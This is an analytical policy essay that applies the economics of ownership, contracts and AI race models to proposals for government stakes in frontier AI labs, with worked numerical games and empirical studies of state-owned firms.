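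Shleifer also points to nonprofits, whose managers gain less from cutting quality. Eggleston (2023) argues in *Nonprofits and the Scope of Government* that a nonprofit with the right mission can credibly signal that it will keep to the spirit of a contract when something unforeseen happens. OpenAI's foundation and Anthropic's trust are attempts at something similar inside companies with private investors. Anthropic's decision to drop a safety commitment because of competition suggests that such structures are only a partial substitute for outside control.

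Hart and colleagues also assume in their model that an extra unit of cost-cutting never does more damage than it saves. They call this a substantive assumption and note that failing to train prison guards might violate it. It is hard to accept for a lab that risks a catastrophe, so the model leaves out the case that worries people most about AI.

Suppose *k* were 3. A private lab that still chose *e* = 4 would gain 8 from speed and destroy safety worth 12. The government would then do better to pay the lab to drop the shortcut than to allow it. But a lab that expected such payments would have a reason to develop dangerous shortcuts.

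Hart and colleagues discuss an extreme case, in which a private company owns a country's nuclear weapons. The company could threaten to withhold them in an emergency, or even to use them against the country, unless the government paid. A general could make the same threats under public control, but the government could dismiss him at once on suspicion alone. With a private company, it would have to wait for a clear breach of contract, and "this might be too late".

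The strongest argument in the theory for public control of the most dangerous AI systems is that evidence of danger may be only suggestive at the point when stopping a model would still help. But this argument supports only the power to act on suspicion, which a legislature could give to an agency that owned no shares.

### Shared ownership

The 1997 model compares full public ownership with full private ownership, but most of the AI proposals would combine them. *Partial Privatization and Incomplete Contracts* (Schmitz, 2001) argues that a combination can be best. A private owner has too strong an incentive to cut costs, and a public manager has no incentive to improve quality. Partial privatisation reduces both problems.

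Schmitz treats partial privatisation as joint ownership, which in this kind of theory usually means that each party has a veto. The state could refuse a dangerous shortcut, and its private partners could refuse a wasteful government scheme. The Sanders bill would come close to this arrangement on matters that go to a shareholder vote. A 5% holding gives the state no veto, so Schmitz's result does not support OpenAI's offer.

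Besley and Ghatak took a different approach in *Government Versus Private Ownership of Public Goods* (2001). They considered goods that benefit people whether or not they help provide them, and concluded that the party that values such a good most should own it, even if someone else does all the investing.

In their example, a government can improve a school at a cost of 2. The improvement is worth 1 to the government and 5 to a charity that cares about the children. Only the government knows how to make the improvement, and the two can't write a contract about quality. If the government owns the school, it will finish the work once it has spent the money, whether or not the charity helps. The charity would therefore get its 5 without paying, and the government would lose 1, so the government never starts.

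If the charity owns the school, neither party gets anything unless they agree to finish the work together. They split the total benefit of 6 equally. The government receives 3 for an investment of 2, and the improvement happens. Ownership by the more caring party works here because it weakens that party's bargaining position and forces it to contribute.

The public has more to lose from an AI catastrophe than a lab's shareholders do, so Besley and Ghatak's result seems to favor state ownership, even though the lab's engineers do the safety work. But they also find that the case for letting the investor own the project is stronger when the investment produces private profit, and frontier models may produce enormous profits. Even a party that places no value on the good itself should be the owner, they find, if its investment is important enough.

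The result can also fail when the parties want different versions of the good, as when one wants a religious school and the other a secular one. In the February 2026 dispute over military and surveillance uses, Anthropic, more than the US government, behaved like the party that cared most. One can't assume that a government values every kind of AI safety more than every lab does.

The reasoning also relies on the parties splitting the gains equally, as Schmitz showed in *Incomplete Contracts and Optimal Ownership of Public Goods*. However much each side values the good, either the government or the other party can be the best owner, depending on how bargaining power is divided. A lab that is the only supplier of a model the military needs would probably get more than half of the gains.

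### Politicians who want votes

All these models assume a government that broadly wants what is good for society. *Politicians and Firms* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1994) instead assumes a politician who wants votes and gets them by making a company hire people it doesn't need. With an AI lab, the politician might push for a data centre in a marginal district or a product launch just before an election.

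Let *J* be the number of unnecessary jobs, *w* the wage and *V*(*J*) the jobs' value to the politician. The politician can give the company a subsidy *T* from the Treasury, at a political cost of *D*(*T*). If the politician and the manager can bribe each other freely, they make the deal that is best for the two of them at the public's expense, choosing *J* so that *V*′ = *w* and *T* so that *D*′ = 1. Neither condition depends on who owns the company, so ownership affects only the size of the bribe.

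Without bribes, a company has more useless jobs when a politician controls hiring than when its manager does. If the politician is in control, moving the profits from the Treasury to private shareholders makes the problem worse, because the shareholders then pay for the favours the politician hands out. A tightly regulated private company can therefore be more politicised than a state-owned one.

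In the basic model, if the manager is in control, the division of profits between the Treasury and private shareholders has no effect, so a passive stake would make no difference. Shleifer and Vishny then add a "decency" constraint, under which politicians can't openly subsidise a company whose private shareholders are already doing very well. A larger Treasury share leaves less of the profit to private shareholders, which makes a subsidy easier to defend. Public ownership of half a profitable AI lab could therefore make subsidies to it politically acceptable, and so encourage its managers to count on a rescue.

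Some evidence supports the part of the model about bribes. Billon and Gillanders (2015), in *State Ownership and Corruption*, found that a one percent increase in state ownership was associated with a $125 reduction in a firm's yearly informal payments. This fits the prediction that politicians extract less in bribes when the Treasury owns more of the profits. However, state-owned firms may differ from private ones in other ways that affect bribery, and the finding has little bearing on safety.

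Hart and colleagues also consider self-interested politicians and find that corruption and patronage have opposite effects. A corrupt politician prefers to privatise a prison, because the buyer will pay a large bribe for a lucrative contract, while a public warden without job security will pay almost nothing. A politician who rewards supporters with jobs prefers to keep the prison public. Whether self-interest strengthens the case for public ownership therefore depends on whether corruption or patronage is the bigger problem.

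In a half-public lab, private shareholders would still gain from buying favours, while officials would have board seats and contracts to hand out. But politicians who want votes won't always favour haste, since delaying a dangerous model could be popular if most voters feared AI. A self-interested government's behaviour depends on public opinion and the electoral calendar, which are a poor basis for technical decisions but don't always lead to less safety.

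### Can the state see the danger?

The 1997 model assumes that the government can see how much quality each shortcut destroys, even if it can't prove it in court. Of the model's assumptions, this one may fit a frontier lab worst. A prison inspector can count injuries, but there is no similar record for AI catastrophes that haven't happened yet. Tests can miss a dangerous ability, and an AI model's developers may not know what it will do in unfamiliar conditions.

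Suppose now that the state in the numerical example sees the commercial gain from speed but not the lost safety. The public manager then bargains over *c* alone and chooses *e* = 1, where ½*c*′ = 1. If the harm is moderate (*k* = 1), the net value is 2.00, which happens to be the best possible. If the harm is large (*k* = 3), the net value falls to zero, while a state that could see the danger would get 0.96 out of a possible 1.00.

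The good result at *k* = 1 is partly luck, but public ownership does improve safety in this model, even without oversight. Public managers gain less from shortcuts and so look for fewer of them. Shleifer calls these weaker rewards "soft incentives". The proposals for partial ownership would provide little of this benefit, because a lab's executives and employees would still own shares and so have much the same reason to hurry whether the state owned 0% or 50% of the rest.

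Ownership may help the state learn more about a company. Schmidt (1995), in *Incomplete Contracts and Privatization*, modelled ownership as determining who has inside information. Schmitz (2023), in *The Proper Scope of Government Reconsidered*, showed that when one side has private information, ownership matters even if the parties can write incentive contracts. This weakens Hart's claim that ownership matters only because contracts are incomplete.

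Better access to information also has drawbacks. *Public-Private Partnerships, Asymmetric Information, and Incomplete Contracts* (Schmitz, 2025) considers a government that wants a contractor to adapt a project when only the contractor knows what the change will cost. Suppose the change is worth 1 to the government and costs the contractor between 0 and 1, with every amount equally likely. A government at arm's length offers ½, and the contractor refuses half the time, although every change would be worth making. The expected gain is 0.375 instead of a possible 0.5.

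A government that works closely with the contractor can find out the true cost and pay exactly that. If the investigation costs less than 0.125, close involvement is better overall. If it costs between 0.125 and 0.25, the government will still investigate because doing so lowers the price it pays, but the total gain is lower than at arm's length. In AI, the change might be an extra safeguard that a lab says is too expensive.

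In this model, however, the government can be closely involved without owning shares. Schmitz's example is government scientists joining a vaccine maker's research team. The model also assumes that the hidden information is about costs, which the contractor knows. But if a lab has missed a danger, a state director can't learn about it from the lab.

### Can a minority shareholder decide anything?

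Suppose the state owns a share *s* of a lab's profits and leaves all decisions to the private owners. If the company pays for its own effort, the private owners receive (1 − *s*)(*c*(*e*) − *e*), which is largest where *c*′ = 1, as before. A passive stake, whether 5% or 50%, therefore does no more for safety here than in the earlier algebra about precautions.

A minority voting stake gives the state more influence only if its votes can affect decisions, and at frontier labs founders, trustees and managers already hold much of the residual control, the right to decide whatever contracts leave open. A golden share's list of vetoes is an incomplete contract and may omit the decision that turns out to matter, such as using a dangerous model inside the company without releasing it.

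Comparing rules with contracts also understates the strength of rules. A government that wants to change a contract has to pay the contractor to agree. Hart and colleagues use this to explain why governments don't privatise foreign policy, because they change it so often that they would constantly be paying the contractor. A legislature can change a safety rule without paying the lab to agree, though courts may limit the change and lobbying may delay it. This flexibility is valuable because nobody knows which AI dangers will matter in two years.

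A law can also transfer residual control over a single decision, as Anthropic's proposal to let an agency block dangerous deployments would. The agency would decide the cases that the written rules don't cover, as an owner does in the model. Hart and colleagues treat the right to run a prison for some years as equivalent to owning it. Their theory therefore supports public control over decisions where haste is very dangerous, but supports public shareholding only if shares are the easiest way to get that control.

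Owning shares might be the easiest way to control a lab if the regulator were slow, badly informed or tied up in court. A majority owner can quickly dismiss a chief executive without proving that anyone broke a rule. But broad discretion is risky whether it comes from ownership or regulation. In Shleifer and Vishny's model, a politician who controls a company through regulation can demand the same favours as one who controls it through ownership, so an official with the power to stop any AI model could also use that power to punish a lab for its politics.

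## What theory says about racing under a shared public owner

Theories of ownership and contracts mostly describe one company dealing with one government. But frontier labs also rush because they compete with each other, and a government that owned part of each lab might weaken that motive. In the early 1990s, economists began studying a simpler case, a research race in which the state owns one of the competitors.

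### A public company in a patent race

Delbono and Denicolò (1991), in *Regulating Innovative Activity*, analysed two companies that compete to make the same invention. The first to succeed takes the whole reward, and the loser can't copy the invention. If both companies are private, they spend too much on research, because part of each one's spending only shifts the reward from the other company to itself.

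In an invented example, a research project costs 10 and raises a company's chance of winning a prize of 100 by 20 percentage points. If 15 of those points come from beating a rival that would have made the invention anyway, the project is worth 20 to the company but only 5 to society. A private company would pay for the project even though a company that cared about society's gain would not.

Delbono and Denicolò replaced one of the private companies with a public one that maximises social welfare. Both companies then invest less than two private ones would, the invention comes later on average, and welfare is higher. Even without regulation, the remaining private company slows down because its rival has become less aggressive.

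This model does not include disasters, so the only harm from haste is wasted effort. If the invention were dangerous, the public company would have another reason to go slowly. But the model assumes that the public company pursues only welfare, and a lab that is 5% or even 50% state-owned is unlikely to do that.

*R&D competition between public and private sectors* (Ishibashi and Matsumura, 2006) reached a less favorable conclusion about the public competitor. According to Poyago-Theotoky's survey in *Mixed Oligopoly and Public Enterprises*, the public research institute in their patent race spends more than is best for society and aims for innovations that are too small. The crucial difference is that competitors in this model choose both how ambitious an invention to attempt and how much to spend on it.

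The two results are compatible because their benchmarks differ. Delbono and Denicolò compare a public company with the private one it replaces, while Ishibashi and Matsumura compare it with the social optimum. A public lab could therefore spend less than a private one but more than is socially optimal. Ishibashi and Matsumura still argue against privatising the institute. Small innovations might suit AI safety, since a modest upgrade is easier to test than a large one, but heavy spending on a series of them would do little to reduce racing.

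Gil Moltó, Poyago-Theotoky and Zikos note in *Public Policy towards R&D in a Mixed Duopoly with Spillovers* that almost all of Delbono and Denicolò's results can reverse when patents don't protect inventions perfectly. Private companies may then do too little research, because each would rather copy than pay for its own, and a public company helps by doing more. AI labs often match one another's new capabilities within months, so a public lab that wanted to maximise welfare, and saw AI as an ordinary useful technology, might speed up AI development.

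Gil Moltó and her co-authors also show that a private company may do either more or less research when a public rival cuts back. In their model, a public and a private company do research to lower their production costs, and some of each company's findings leak to the other. If less than about a third leaks, the private company does more research when the public one does less. If more leaks, it does less too. The one-third threshold comes from a model of cost-cutting research and can't be applied precisely to AI, but a government that slowed down one lab would face the same uncertainty about how the others would respond.

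### Enmity between labs

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which too little safety can cause a disaster. Each of *n* teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *q* between 0 and 1. The team whose capability minus safety is highest builds the first powerful AI. The AI works with probability equal to that team's *q*, and otherwise causes a disaster.

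A team receives 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* now stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

Consider a team that does not know anyone's capability, including its own. If it lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *q* × *e*, so the expected gain is *εqe*/*μ*. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has added *ε* to the risk of disaster, an expected loss of *ε*/*n*. Gain and loss balance at

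*q* = *μ*/(*en*),

or at full safety if this exceeds 1.

With two teams, *μ* = 1 and maximum enmity, *q* is 0.5 and the risk of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the risk is 80%. Halving enmity makes the two-team race completely safe and lowers the risk with five teams to 60%.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing technology or merging teams. Shared ownership resembles a partial merger, since an owner with shares in two rival labs gains something when either succeeds. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on the same model to study another way of sharing the prize, in which labs promise to give away part of any extraordinary profits.

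In the model, disaster is more likely when teams know one another's capabilities, because a leader with a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. In the two-team example with maximum enmity, this knowledge raises the risk from 50% to 67%. Governments that put directors on several labs' boards could therefore make the labs more reckless if those directors pass this information between them.

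### What later models changed

Armstrong and colleagues model one decisive contest in which nobody can respond to a rival's actions. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking companies that can change their speed at any time. A safety threshold, which could represent progress in safety research, rises at a fixed rate. When the more advanced company gets ahead of the threshold, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

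The companies race if the risk is low and hold back if it is high, because racing is then no longer an equilibrium. At intermediate risk, either outcome can persist, depending largely on what each company expects the other to do. The companies could then slow down without a shared owner, though a government that both trusted might help them settle on the slower outcome. Fudenberg and Koh assume that the companies ignore harm to everyone else, and note that holding back would be easier to sustain if the companies gave that harm any weight. A public owner with real influence might make them do so.

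Their result on information runs against the earlier warning. If labs can hide their progress until they release a product, cheating on a mutual slowdown is more tempting, because the cheater can build a longer lead before its rival notices. In a single contest, news of a close rival only alarms a lab, but over a long race it also lets each lab check that the others are holding back. Since real labs watch and respond to one another for years, directors who knew about unreleased models at several labs would probably do more good than harm.

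Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, distinguishes two reasons labs rush. A lab bears only part of the danger it creates, and it wants to beat the other labs. A shared owner would mostly affect the second reason, because an investor with equal stakes in all the labs doesn't care which one finishes first.

In Gan's main scenario, three racing labs take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe along the way. A common rule that served the labs' joint interests would extend this period to 69 months and reduce the chance to 4.1%. Removing the contest to be first closes more than 90% of the gap in risk between racing and following the common rule, or 69% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is only 25%. These shares depend on which of two motives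 is removed first, and averaging over both orders lowers them to 65% and 44%.

The 18 months and the 75% are judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan set the strength of the contest so that labs in the model would choose the assumed speed, which means the model can't establish that real labs are that eager to win. It does show that an owner of all the labs would have a strong financial reason to slow them down if they are, even without counting harm to the public.

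Later work also differs on who suffers from a disaster. In *To regulate or not* (2019), a developer that cuts corners moves faster but may lose everything it has gained, while its careful rivals are unharmed. This describes a scandal or a failed product better than a catastrophe. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a disaster hits all competitors alike, so its size does not affect whether each one deploys or waits. That conclusion seems too strong for a lab whose own haste adds to the risk, because waiting would also protect the lab itself.

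Experimental evidence is scarce. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of people choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Neither the level of risk nor the participants' willingness to take risks explained their choices as the researchers had expected. Their choices seemed to depend on how the opponent behaved, how they themselves had played at the start, and whether they feared falling behind. An investor who also holds shares in a rival has less reason to fear second place, but those shares do little to reassure a chief executive whose reputation depends on being first.

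### A worked game

The numbers in this game are illustrative. Two labs compete for a prize worth 100, and each can be careful or fast. If both are careful, each wins half the time and the risk of disaster is 5%. If only one is fast, it wins 90% of the time and the risk is 20%. If both are fast, each wins half the time, but the risk is 35%. A disaster wipes out the prize, so two careful labs can each expect 0.5 × 0.95 × 100 = 47.5.

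| | Lab B is careful | Lab B is fast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lab A is careful | 47.5 each | A gets 8, B gets 72 |
| Lab A is fast | A gets 72, B gets 8 | 32.5 each |

A lab gets 24.5 more by being fast than by being careful, whatever its rival does. Both labs therefore go fast and get 32.5 each, although they would each get 47.5 if both were careful.

Suppose each lab also gives some weight to its rival's payoff. A lab that switches from fast to careful loses 24.5 and its rival gains 39.5, so switching is worthwhile only if the weight is at least 24.5/39.5, or about 0.62.

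Shared ownership could create such a weight. Economists call the holding of shares in competing companies by the same investor common ownership, and they often assume that managers serve each shareholder in proportion to its influence. Let the state own a share *s* of both labs, and let each lab have one other owner, who has no shares in the rival. If influence is proportional to shares, lab A's managers maximise

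*s* × *s*(*A* + *B*) + (1 − *s*) × (1 − *s*)*A*,

where *A* and *B* are the labs' payoffs. The first term is the state's influence times its return from both labs, and the second is the private owner's influence times its return from lab A. Collecting the terms shows that lab A gives lab B's payoff a weight of

*s*²/(*s*² + (1 − *s*)²)

relative to its own. This is 0.003 if the state owns 5% of both labs, and 0.5 if it owns half. Even half falls short of 0.62, so a state that cared only about its returns would need about 56%.

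A state may also care about the harm *D* that a disaster would do to people outside the companies. A lab that switches to careful lowers the risk of disaster by 15 percentage points, which is worth 0.15*D* to the state. Care then wins if

0.15*sD* + 39.5*s*² > 24.5(*s*² + (1 − *s*)²).

| State's holding in both labs | Weight on the rival | Outside harm needed for care |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Passive, of any size | 0 | No amount is enough |
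| 5%, with votes | 0.003 | About 2,940 |
| 25%, with votes | 0.10 | About 340 |
| 50%, with votes | 0.50 | About 32 |
| 56%, with votes | 0.62 | None |

If the prize is $1 trillion, a state that owns half of each lab makes them careful once a disaster would cost outsiders about $320 billion. If it owns only 5% of each, the damage would have to exceed $29 trillion, roughly what the US economy produces in a year. As in the earlier models, a passive stake has no effect.

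Holding half the shares puts a weight of 0.5 on the rival's payoff, which corresponds to an enmity of 0.5 in Armstrong and colleagues' model. The two-team race is completely safe at that level in their model, but in this game the weight isn't quite enough unless the state also counts outside harm. A 5% holding achieves almost nothing in either model, and in theirs it leaves enmity at 0.997 and the risk at about 50%.

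The weights depend heavily on who holds the other shares. If the remaining 95% of each lab belonged to 950 separate investors with 0.1% each, the formula would give a state with 5% a weight of 0.72, enough to make both labs careful. This is implausible because a 5% shareholder rarely runs a company just because the other shareholders are small. Founders and trustees hold much of the power at frontier labs, which lowers the weight. If the state had half the financial stake but only a quarter of the votes at each lab, the weight would be 0.25. Some private investors already own shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic, and their holdings have not visibly ended the race.

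The formula also treats every decision as a compromise among the owners. A state with a firm majority on both boards would not need to compromise, and would have both labs be careful for purely financial reasons, because two careful labs earn 95 in total, while two fast labs earn only 65.

### Labs that stop competing

A lab that cares about its rival's profits has less reason to undercut the rival's prices, hire away the rival's engineers or improve its own products. The shared owner might make AI both safer and more expensive. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who fear that government efforts to slow AI would mostly protect the established companies and their profits. A government that owned half of those companies would share in those profits.

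American antitrust law would probably hinder a joint slowdown. The Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade, and sharing an owner would not make it legally safe for the labs to negotiate one. The Clayton Act forbids share purchases that may substantially lessen competition, but it exempts shares that an investor buys solely for investment and does not use to reduce competition. The law therefore restricts passive stakes least, but these stakes do not improve safety in the game-theoretic model.

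Congress could write an exception for government holdings, but the Sanders bill instead bans coordination, which would rule out much of the influence that the weights represent. A narrower exception could let the state coordinate safety tests and pauses but not prices or wages. That line would be hard to draw in practice, because a pause also keeps a competing product off the market.

A rule that binds every lab avoids part of this problem. Gan's common rule limits how much of its computing power each lab can use to make its AI more capable, but still lets the labs compete for customers. The labs wouldn't need a shared owner, though someone would have to enforce the rule. Congress could also exempt safety agreements between labs from antitrust law without buying shares in the labs.

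### A stake in only one lab

If other labs refused to match OpenAI's 5% offer, the government would own part of OpenAI and none of its rivals. The weight on a rival's payoff would then be zero, because the government would earn nothing if the rival won.

A state that owns part of only one lab could still change that lab's behaviour out of concern for outside harm. If it held half of the lab's shares and votes, it would make the lab careful once *D* reached about 163, five times the threshold for a state that owns half of both labs. The other lab would stay fast. The risk of disaster would fall from 35% to 20%, instead of to 5%, and the careful lab would win only a tenth of the time. Gan likewise finds that when one lab alone adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only partly, and risk falls much less than under a rule for every lab.

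A state that also regulates the labs would get the highest return by imposing strict safety rules on the competitor and lenient ones on its own lab. In the game, its half of lab A is worth 36 if it forces only lab B to be careful, compared with 23.75 if both labs are careful and 16.25 if both are fast. Even an honest official could come to favor this policy, because it is easy to believe that the lab one knows from the inside is the safer of the two.

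The temptation is far weaker at a 5% stake, where the state would gain about 2 from the same policy compared with a race between two fast labs. Equal stakes in every lab would largely remove the temptation, which is a good reason for the government not to accept OpenAI's shares unless other labs also contribute. The government would still favour the labs in its portfolio over start-ups and foreign companies.

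### National champions

A government that owned part of every American lab would still have no shares in most Chinese ones. It might treat its own labs as national champions, companies that a state supports so that they can beat foreign competitors. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 projects in 37 countries working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Few of these projects are near the frontier, but many would remain outside any one country's portfolio.

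Trade theory gives some support to the worry that a public owner who holds back in a domestic race may compete aggressively when the losers are foreigners. Poyago-Theotoky describes a model from 1994 in which several countries share a market, and some have a public company that maximizes only its own country's welfare. The countries with public companies end up as net exporters.

In the worked game, suppose two countries each fully own one lab and count only the harm to their own people. Each chooses care if that harm exceeds about 163. If each government also expects military advantages from winning, worth 100 on top of the commercial prize, this threshold doubles to about 327. State ownership can thus either calm an international race or intensify it, depending on whether governments give more weight to protecting their citizens or to beating their rivals.

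Governments can want to win without owning anything, so ownership doesn't account for all of this rivalry. A stake adds a financial reason to want foreign labs to fail and more power to make domestic labs hurry. Secrecy could make matters worse. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that racing would encourage secrecy and make it much harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research. If hidden progress weakens mutual restraint, as Fudenberg and Koh find, it would be especially hard to get state-owned labs that kept military secrets to slow down together.

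Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reject the assumption that a country is better off racing whatever its opponent does. They argue that racing makes the opponent more likely to race and that its benefits may be smaller than they look. If they are right, a government that understood its own interest would hold its labs back. A state owner could quickly slow its labs if it accepted this argument, but it could also quickly speed them up if it believed racing was in its interest.

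### Shares for the whole world

If shared ownership can soften a domestic race, selling shares to foreigners might soften a race between countries. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes that one or more companies develop AGI under government rules, while people and governments around the world buy their shares. For example, a foreign power might be allowed to own up to 20%. Shares with extra votes could be reserved for citizens of countries that accept a common framework for responsible AI.

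Bostrom wants potential rivals to profit from the leading lab's success and to have some say in its decisions. He presents this as an alternative to nationalisation, which would exclude 95.8% of the world's population if the United States did it. The Sanders fund has the same drawback because it would pay only Americans. In the version of Bostrom's proposal with a single leading company, the host government might hinder that company's competitors and waive antitrust enforcement so that the company could buy them. That would remove much of the domestic race but create something close to a monopoly.

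He concedes that states such as China would probably continue their own projects, since the United States might refuse to sell them its best systems. Their shares might make them hurry somewhat less. The worked game has a similar result. A foreign government that owned all of its own lab and 20% of an American one would give the American lab's payoff a weight of 0.2, far below 0.62. But if it also counted harm to its own people, the shares would lower the level of harm at which it chose care from about 163 to about 111.

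Some critics doubt that foreign investors could rely on their rights. According to the overview *open global investment comparisons and critique*, China restricts foreign investment and controls its companies closely, and the United States may be unable to credibly promise never to nationalise a lab. Bostrom replied that this affects how likely the model is to be adopted, not how desirable it is, and that strong demand for American bonds shows that investors still trust the country's financial commitments. But lending money to the American government requires less trust than expecting it to respect a large Chinese holding in a company its armed forces depend on.

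Another critic, Wei Dai, objected that the plan would reward founders and early investors for increasing the danger to humanity. Bostrom answered that existing law does not tax people for creating such risks and that punishing them retroactively might be a mistake. He would accept higher taxes, though, if they stopped well short of confiscation.

The most important objection concerning racing is that the plan does not lead towards a pause. Bostrom accepts that a different proposal would suit a pause better, and he offered this one without strong conviction, as an option to compare with others. Wide shareholding might even make a pause harder. Bostrom wants powerful people to own shares so that they will defend the company against expropriation, and those same people would have reason to oppose a government that told the company to stop.

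## Studies of many firms on risk-taking and disclosure

In theory, a state shareholder could make a company more or less careful. A state that wants steady employment may discourage risk-taking, but managers who expect a public rescue may take more risks. Economists have looked for both effects in data on privatised companies, banks and listed firms. They mostly measured financial risk, not accident risk, but their results help show which features of a government stake change a company's behaviour.

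### Steadier earnings at privatised companies

When governments privatise a company, they often sell only some of the shares. *The role of state and foreign owners in corporate risk-taking* (Boubakri, Cosset and Saffar, 2013) compared 381 newly privatised companies in 57 countries. The companies in which the state had kept a larger stake took less risk.

An earlier version of the study, *Corporate Risk-Taking in Privatized Firms* (Boubakri, Cosset and Saffar, 2011), covered 190 companies in 36 countries and excluded banks. It measured how much each company's annual earnings, as a percentage of its assets, varied over four years, and adjusted for size, debt, growth, profitability, country, industry and year. An increase in the state's share from 13% to 65% was associated with a fall in this volatility from 4.1 to 2.6 percentage points. That is a 37% reduction, though the paper reports 58%,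 apparently because it divides the change by 2.6 rather than 4.1.

Political ties on the board seemed to matter as much as state ownership. Earnings were 38% less volatile where the state kept a majority, and 39% less volatile where a current or former politician or senior official sat on the board. Boubakri and colleagues suggest that governments appoint managers who are good at dealing with politicians, and steer companies away from projects that might lead to lost jobs and votes.

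A company can be cautious in this way without being concerned about safety. In the 2011 version, the link between state ownership and low risk was stronger in countries where governments were more likely to seize private wealth. A company that expects the government to take its gains has little reason to attempt ambitious projects, but that prospect doesn't give it any particular reason to test its products more carefully.

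Jaslowitzer, Megginson and Rapp (2016), in *Disentangling the Effects of State Ownership on Investment*, found similar caution at 312 listed European companies in which a government held at least 5%. They matched each company with a private one of similar size and industry and followed both groups from 1997 to 2013. The companies with state owners invested less, raised investment less when their share price suggested good opportunities, and cut spending less during the financial crisis.

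State owners also seemed reluctant to let these companies issue new shares, which would have reduced the state's percentage. Companies that needed outside money therefore depended more on the cash they already had. A state shareholder with the same reluctance could slow a lab that keeps selling stock to pay for chips. But a 5% shareholder could rarely block a stock sale, and under the Sanders bill the government would receive matching shares whenever the lab issued new ones, so its percentage would not fall.

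### Riskier lending at privatised banks

Banks show the opposite pattern. *Post-Privatization State Ownership and Bank Risk-Taking* (Boubakri, El Ghoul and colleagues, 2019) compared privatised banks in 45 countries with similar listed banks that had never been state-owned. The privatised banks took more risk, and the partly privatised ones took more than those the state had sold completely. Risk also rose with the size of the state's remaining share.

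The bank study gives two explanations. Politicians may use a bank for their own purposes, for example by having it lend to favoured borrowers who are unlikely to repay. The bank may also expect a rescue, a problem that the economist János Kornai described around 1980 as the soft budget constraint.

An invented example shows how the expectation of a state rescue encourages bad gambles. A company can borrow 100 for a project that has an even chance of returning 180 or nothing. The average return is 90, so the project should not go ahead. Lenders who had to bear the loss would demand 200 back if it succeeded, more than the 180 it would return. If lenders expect the state to repay them after a failure, they will ask for only 100 (ignoring interest). The owners then make 80 half the time, an average gain of 40, and the state loses 100 half the time, an average loss of 50.

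In this example, the state would lose even if it owned shares. With half the company, it would get 20 of the owners' 40 and lose 30 on balance. With 5%, it would lose 48. Either way, it would do better to prevent the project, but only the larger stake might give it enough votes to do so. The worst combination is a stake that makes lenders more confident of a rescue but gives the state no control.

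Evidence on borrowing suggests that company size matters a lot. De Haas, Guriev and Stepanov (2023), in *State Ownership and Corporate Leverage Around the World*, used data on almost 4 million firms in 89 countries from 2000 to 2019. Within the same country, industry and year, firms with any state ownership had debt-to-assets ratios about 5 percentage points lower than other firms, even when the state owned as little as 1%. Lenders apparently feared political interference more than they valued state support.

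The pattern reversed among the largest firms, those with more than about $3 billion in assets, where state ownership was associated with more debt and cheaper credit. De Haas and colleagues attribute this to implicit bailout guarantees. Anthropic's cash alone far exceeds that threshold. A lab that announced a government stake could probably borrow more easily, although to some extent so could any company that lenders thought the government needed.

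The value of a guarantee also depends on economic conditions. De Haas and colleagues cite work by Borisova and co-authors on the bonds of 226 large companies. Companies with government owners paid more to borrow than the others in normal years, but less during the global financial crisis. The bank study likewise found that the link between state ownership and risk was stronger during the crisis. A government stake in a lab might therefore look harmless for years and start to affect lenders only when the AI industry got into trouble.

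Jaslowitzer and co-authors found no support for the soft budget constraint at the European companies they studied. Their sample included companies with state holdings as small as 5%, and state owners who resist issuing shares are not generous with money. The soft budget constraint therefore seems to depend on what the company does and how badly the state needs it, so state ownership alone is not enough to assume it exists.

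### Why states own the companies they do

The contrast between banks and other companies could also arise without ownership having any effect. Governments may prefer to keep electricity and water companies, whose earnings are naturally steady. Utilities made up 28% of the companies in the 2011 study, and some of the companies were monopolies. Governments may also be unable to sell their shares in weak banks. State ownership would then be associated with low risk outside banking and high risk within it.

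In *The political economy of residual state ownership in privatized firms*, Boubakri, Cosset and colleagues examined 221 privatised companies in 27 emerging countries. They found that a country's political system and the constraints on its leaders helped determine how large a stake the state kept. Both may also affect how companies behave.

The researchers tried to deal with this by comparing companies within the same country and industry in the 2011 study, and by matching banks with similar characteristics in the bank study. These methods account for differences that researchers can observe, but not for those that only the government knew about when it decided what to sell, such as an old power plant in poor condition or a large loan that was about to go bad.

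Voluntary stakes in AI labs would create a new version of the problem. A lab that expects to need public money or lenient regulation has more reason to offer shares than one that does not. If labs with government shareholders later took more risk, part of the reason might be that labs already inclined to take risks were more likely to offer shares. The Sanders bill avoids this by including every large AI company, but that would leave no comparable American lab without a government owner.

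### German banks that lost a guarantee

A change imposed from outside gives better evidence of cause and effect. Local governments own Germany's savings banks and used to guarantee their debts. In July 2001, after private banks complained of unfair competition, pressure from the European Union led to the end of the guarantees. The local governments remained the owners, so researchers could study the effect of removing the guarantees alone.

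*The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk Taking* (Gropp, Gruendl and Guettler, 2010) used records of 87,702 business customers of 452 savings banks from 1996 to 2006. After the decision, the banks dropped many of their riskiest borrowers. The average borrower's financial health, measured by a score that predicts bankruptcy, improved by 7.5%. The average loan shrank by 17.2%, and interest rates rose by 0.46 percentage points.

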